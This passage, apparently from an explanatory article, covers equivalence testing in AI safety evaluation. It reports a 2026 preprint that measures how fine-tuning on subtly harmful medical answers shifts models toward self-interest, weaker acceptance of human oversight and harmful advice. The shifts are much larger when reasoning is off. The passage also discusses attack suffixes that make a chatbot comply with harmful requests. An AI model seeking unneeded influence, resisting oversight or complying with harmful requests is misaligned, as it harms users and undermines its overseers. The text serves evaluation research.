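A tester who sets a margin of 5 percentage points agrees to ignore any smaller rise. For a chatbot that complies with 1% of harmful requests, this would mean ignoring a nearly sixfold increase. A small change in the margin can also change the verdict. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03.

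In medicine, the margin can be based on what patients report. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because patients with back pain start to report feeling "slightly better" rather than "equal" at that point. Attack researchers have no agreed basis for a margin. Lakens suggests that researchers without a practical or theoretical basis can use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is a poor rule for safety claims because it gives smaller experiments wider margins.

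Tomek and colleagues say that the margin should depend on the consequences of acting on the result, and that researchers should justify it openly. For an attack, those consequences depend on how many people will use the model, how much harm one answer can do and how often an attacker can try again. A developer who wants to call a model robust has an incentive to choose a wide margin, so it would be better for a customer or a regulator to set it before anyone sees the data.

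### What an average can hide

Suppose a suffix has no effect on 294 of 300 requests but makes the chatbot comply every time with the other six. The average compliance rate rises by 2 percentage points, with a 90% interval of about 0.7 to 3.3. This result passes an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, even though an attacker who finds one of those six requests will succeed every time.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out and leave accuracy unchanged. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models, and in 145 of them the two had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of those 145, the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right. The tester should therefore report the number of changed outcomes in each direction and look at the prompts that produced them.

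Whatever margin it uses, an equivalence test on one suffix doesn't show robustness to attacks that weren't tested. It supports a claim only about that suffix, for prompts like those tested and with the model's settings unchanged. Changing even one setting can matter a great deal, as the next study found.

### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, released the preprint *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* in October 2026. It is about whether further training changes a model's general tendencies. Kaplan argues that a behavioural test should be calibrated like a laboratory scale, which must give the same reading when the same object is weighed twice, and the correct reading for a known weight.

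Kaplan's questions covered self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't require), acceptance of human oversight, and refusal of harmful requests. The first two sets had 30 questions each, in six wordings, and the third had 35 single questions. Another language model classified each answer as aligned or not. He tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such reasoning phase.

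In the null tests, each of the 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

Testing a change that should have no effect can also reveal software bugs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, included a faster method of generating text that provably leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, apart from rounding. During development, this check exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

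When the classifier scored 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, while the models' own randomness (Wang's prediction noise) accounted for 73% to 96%. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a better classifier would. This comparison covers only the classifier's random errors, because rescoring can't reveal a consistent bias.

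The smallest shift in self-interest that the instrument could detect was about 3 points with Qwen's reasoning on. It was 6.5 to 11 points with reasoning off or on Llama, because the answers varied more. For harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points, so a non-significant result there is weak evidence that refusals held up.

A null test alone doesn't show that an instrument works, because an instrument that always reads zero would also pass. Kaplan therefore tested changes of known strength by training copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows the change in the rate of aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points, relative to a copy trained only on correct answers.

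| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights had already shifted by 30 points when 75% of the answers were harmful. Measurements of the model's internal activity also changed steadily as the harmful share increased. On new medical questions, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% of the time with it off.

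**Equivalence bounds.** For each comparison that showed no shift, Kaplan reported the smallest range around zero that contained the 90% interval. The range was ±2.9 points for the 75% copy with reasoning on and ±4.3 for a second copy trained the same way. It was ±9.2 for the 25% copy with reasoning off, so that result is inconclusive. Kaplan had not fixed a margin in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such bounds "exclusion bounds" because they rule out larger effects without establishing that smaller ones are negligible.

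The ±2.9 margin is also somewhat too narrow. Kaplan ran the 75% copy and its reference on different servers, and the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers. His null tests could not detect this variation because both rounds of answers came from the same setup.

An equivalence test with a 5-point margin would have correctly passed the 75% copy when the model reasoned before answering. But an operator who switched off reasoning to save money would get a very different model. Even reasoning limited to 256 tokens was enough to shrink the shift from 21 points to 5.

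It is unclear why reasoning has this effect. The training answers contained no reasoning, so the training may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence. With reasoning on, nearly all answers were already aligned, which left little room for differences to show. This *ceiling effect* is part of the explanation, but it can't account for most of a 30-point gap.

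Kaplan's preliminary run is another case in which an average hid a large change. The fully harmful copy's aligned rate across seven tendencies combined fell by a non-significant 2.6 points (95% interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4), but self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the main experiments so that he wasn't testing the effect on the data that had suggested it.

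The study has one author, covers two small models and has not been peer reviewed yet. The finding about reasoning rests on Qwen alone, with one training run for most of the harmful shares. Two judge models rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. Kaplan did not study models that deliberately hide a change. It is still unknown whether reasoning also conceals shifts in larger models.
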